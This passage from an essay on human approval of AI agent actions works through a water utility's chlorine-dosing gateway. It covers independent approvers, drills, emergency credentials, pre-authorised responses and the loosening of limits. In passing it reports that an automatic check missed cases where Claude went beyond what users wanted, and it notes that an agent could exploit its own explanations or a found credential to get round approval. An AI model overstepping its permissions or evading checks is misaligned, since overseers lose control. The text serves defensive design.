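Anthropic tries to make its automatic check independent of the agent. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. In Anthropic's tests, the check worked less well when the model also received the agent's messages and command results.

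The utility could apply the same idea to people. One approver could work from the gateway's readings, while the other asks an operator to measure the chlorine by hand. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own, or rely on the agent's account of why the change is necessary.

### Choosing and testing approvers

Nuclear forces sometimes require authorisation from two people who report to different superiors, so that a single bad order or a shared interest can't sway both. At the utility, one approver could come from operations and the other from a water-quality team whose manager has no production targets. The gateway would block a hazardous change without both signatures.

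Two approvers can each rely on the other to catch mistakes. In a simulated flying task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, two-person teams were as likely as people working alone to follow incorrect automated instructions and to miss problems that the automation failed to report. The utility should therefore ask each approver to record a separate reason, based on evidence that the other has not supplied.

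The US military also screens people who work with nuclear weapons and removes them from duty if illness, drinking or medication might affect their judgment. A water utility hardly needs a programme that intrusive, but it should check that its approvers know the plant. In the Dissanayake study, knowing Python helped people find defects, but experience with agents did not, and a course on AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Training should therefore cover chlorine chemistry thoroughly, as well as the weaknesses of language models.

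Approvers can also lose their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged reliance on AI weakens the abilities an overseer needs. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying work. At the plant, each approver might set doses by hand for one shift a week. They draw on research about automation in general and did not test these measures on people who oversee AI agents.

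Drills are the most direct way to test whether approval works. Airport scanners occasionally add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag to check whether the screener notices. The utility could plant a bad dose request among the real ones, with a marker that makes the gateway reject it even if the approver signs. An approver who received one planted request a week would see about 50 a year, enough for a rough estimate of how often they catch bad requests. If they caught 35, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 56 to 81 per cent.

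Drills with feedback may improve performance as well as measure it. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of hidden defects, up from 28 per cent, although practice may explain part of the increase. The effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that frequent drills would work better than an annual exercise.

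IMDA recommends auditing how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any approver's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself. If 1 in 1,000 of the utility's hazardous requests is bad, an approver who sees ten a day should reject only three or four a year, so a rate near zero could come from someone who judges every request correctly or someone who approves everything. The utility can use drills to distinguish the two because it knows the right answer in advance. Response times also help, since an approver who takes four seconds over a dose change can't have checked the flow meter.

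### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends that agents refuse an action by default if human supervisors are unreachable, which raises the always/never dilemma again. Refusing is sensible for a payment, which can usually wait until morning. It is less clearly safe for water treatment, and it can be dangerous in cyber defence, where an intruder keeps working while an agent waits for permission to disconnect a computer.

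The utility can at least make it likely that somebody answers. The gateway could contact the shift supervisor, then a deputy, then an on-call engineer, each with their own key. Many organisations also keep a sealed emergency credential for a person to use if everyone else is unreachable. Using it should alert somebody outside the shift and give access for an hour at most. If the agent can find that credential, or if staff start using it to save time, it stops being a real check, like the string of zeros in the Minuteman launch centres.

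For faster emergencies, the utility could authorise a few responses in advance. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm, and *D* the damage that a genuine attack does while the agent waits for a person. If an immediate response prevents that damage, it is better on average when

*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, which means *q* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

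Suppose a 30-minute wait for approval lets an intruder do $20,000 of damage. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake costs $200, so the agent should disconnect it at once if the alarm has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. Disconnecting the plant's control network by mistake costs $200,000, so the alarm would have to be at least 91 per cent likely to be genuine. The utility could reasonably authorise the agent in advance to disconnect laptops and leave decisions about the network to a person. But if waiting would cost $2 million, the threshold for disconnecting the network would fall to 9 per cent, and requiring approval could be more dangerous than letting the agent act alone.

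### Permission in advance

An attacker who knows about an authorised response can try to trigger it. If a utility's agent disconnects any computer that seems to be infected, the attacker can make a healthy one look infected so that the agent disconnects it. An agent that decides for itself when an emergency exists also has permission to act when it is wrong. The trigger should therefore come from an instrument or program that the agent can't change. The agent should be able to use the response only a few times, because disconnecting one laptop may be harmless but disconnecting all of them would close the office. The response should also be reversible and should end unless a person renews it.

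People also tend to grant advance permissions far too broadly. By June 2026, about 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any command without asking. Another 43 per cent had allowed it to run any program written in a language such as Python, a permission Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

Other people avoid deciding. Some of Yan's participants set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent for people who had to approve every action. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel safer, but the study can't establish that, and Yan did not assign all participants at random.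 The 16 "never" rules did work, blocking 31 excessive actions without anyone needing to pay attention at the time.

### Who may raise a limit

An approver who finds the gateway annoying may ask for a wider dosing band instead of signing more changes. The person who approves individual doses should not be able to grant that request, because a wider band removes the need for many future approvals. A sensible rule would make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. Any operator could narrow the band immediately, but widening it would require a new hazard rating, agreement from both chains of responsibility, and an expiry date after which the old band returns.

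Commercial pressure mostly favours raising limits. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although the people who adopt it may already be more productive. Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told it not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. If so, an employer could mistake approvals from tired staff for evidence that the agent is reliable, and raise the agent's limits.

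Removing an approval step can also look successful for a long time. Reviewing ten actions a day for five minutes each takes about 300 hours a year. Suppose the agent proposes a seriously bad dose once every three years on average. If the utility stopped reviewing, it would start saving that time immediately and have about a 72 per cent chance of getting through the first year without one. The manager who made the change might have moved to another job before anything went wrong.

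Anthropic gains when its agents work for longer without interruption, but its experiment is still good evidence that routine approval of commands achieves little. For that kind of work, an automatic check seems safer than a bored user. Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That error rate may be acceptable for a coding project with backups, but not for a system that can release unlimited chlorine.

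### Harmful orders from the right person

Even with careful procedures, an attentive, properly authorised manager can order something harmful. A water utility's director might order a lower chlorine dose to save money, and the agent would submit the request with a genuine signature. The signature would show only who gave the order, as authentication does for a president's launch order.

The gateway's fixed limits help here if the director can't change them alone. An outside regulator could hold one of the keys needed to widen the dosing band. The water-quality approver could also have the right to refuse, and be protected from dismissal for doing so. Both measures can obstruct a director who is right, for example when unusual contamination calls for a dose above the normal range, so the regulator would need someone on call at night.

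Oversight by people who answer to the same boss gives much less protection. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River to save money. An emergency manager appointed by the state's governor was running the city, and the state's environmental agency did not require the treatment that would have stopped the river water from corroding the pipes. Lead got into the drinking water, and state officials dismissed complaints for more than a year. Residents, a local paediatrician and researchers from Virginia Tech proved them wrong with their own water samples and blood tests.
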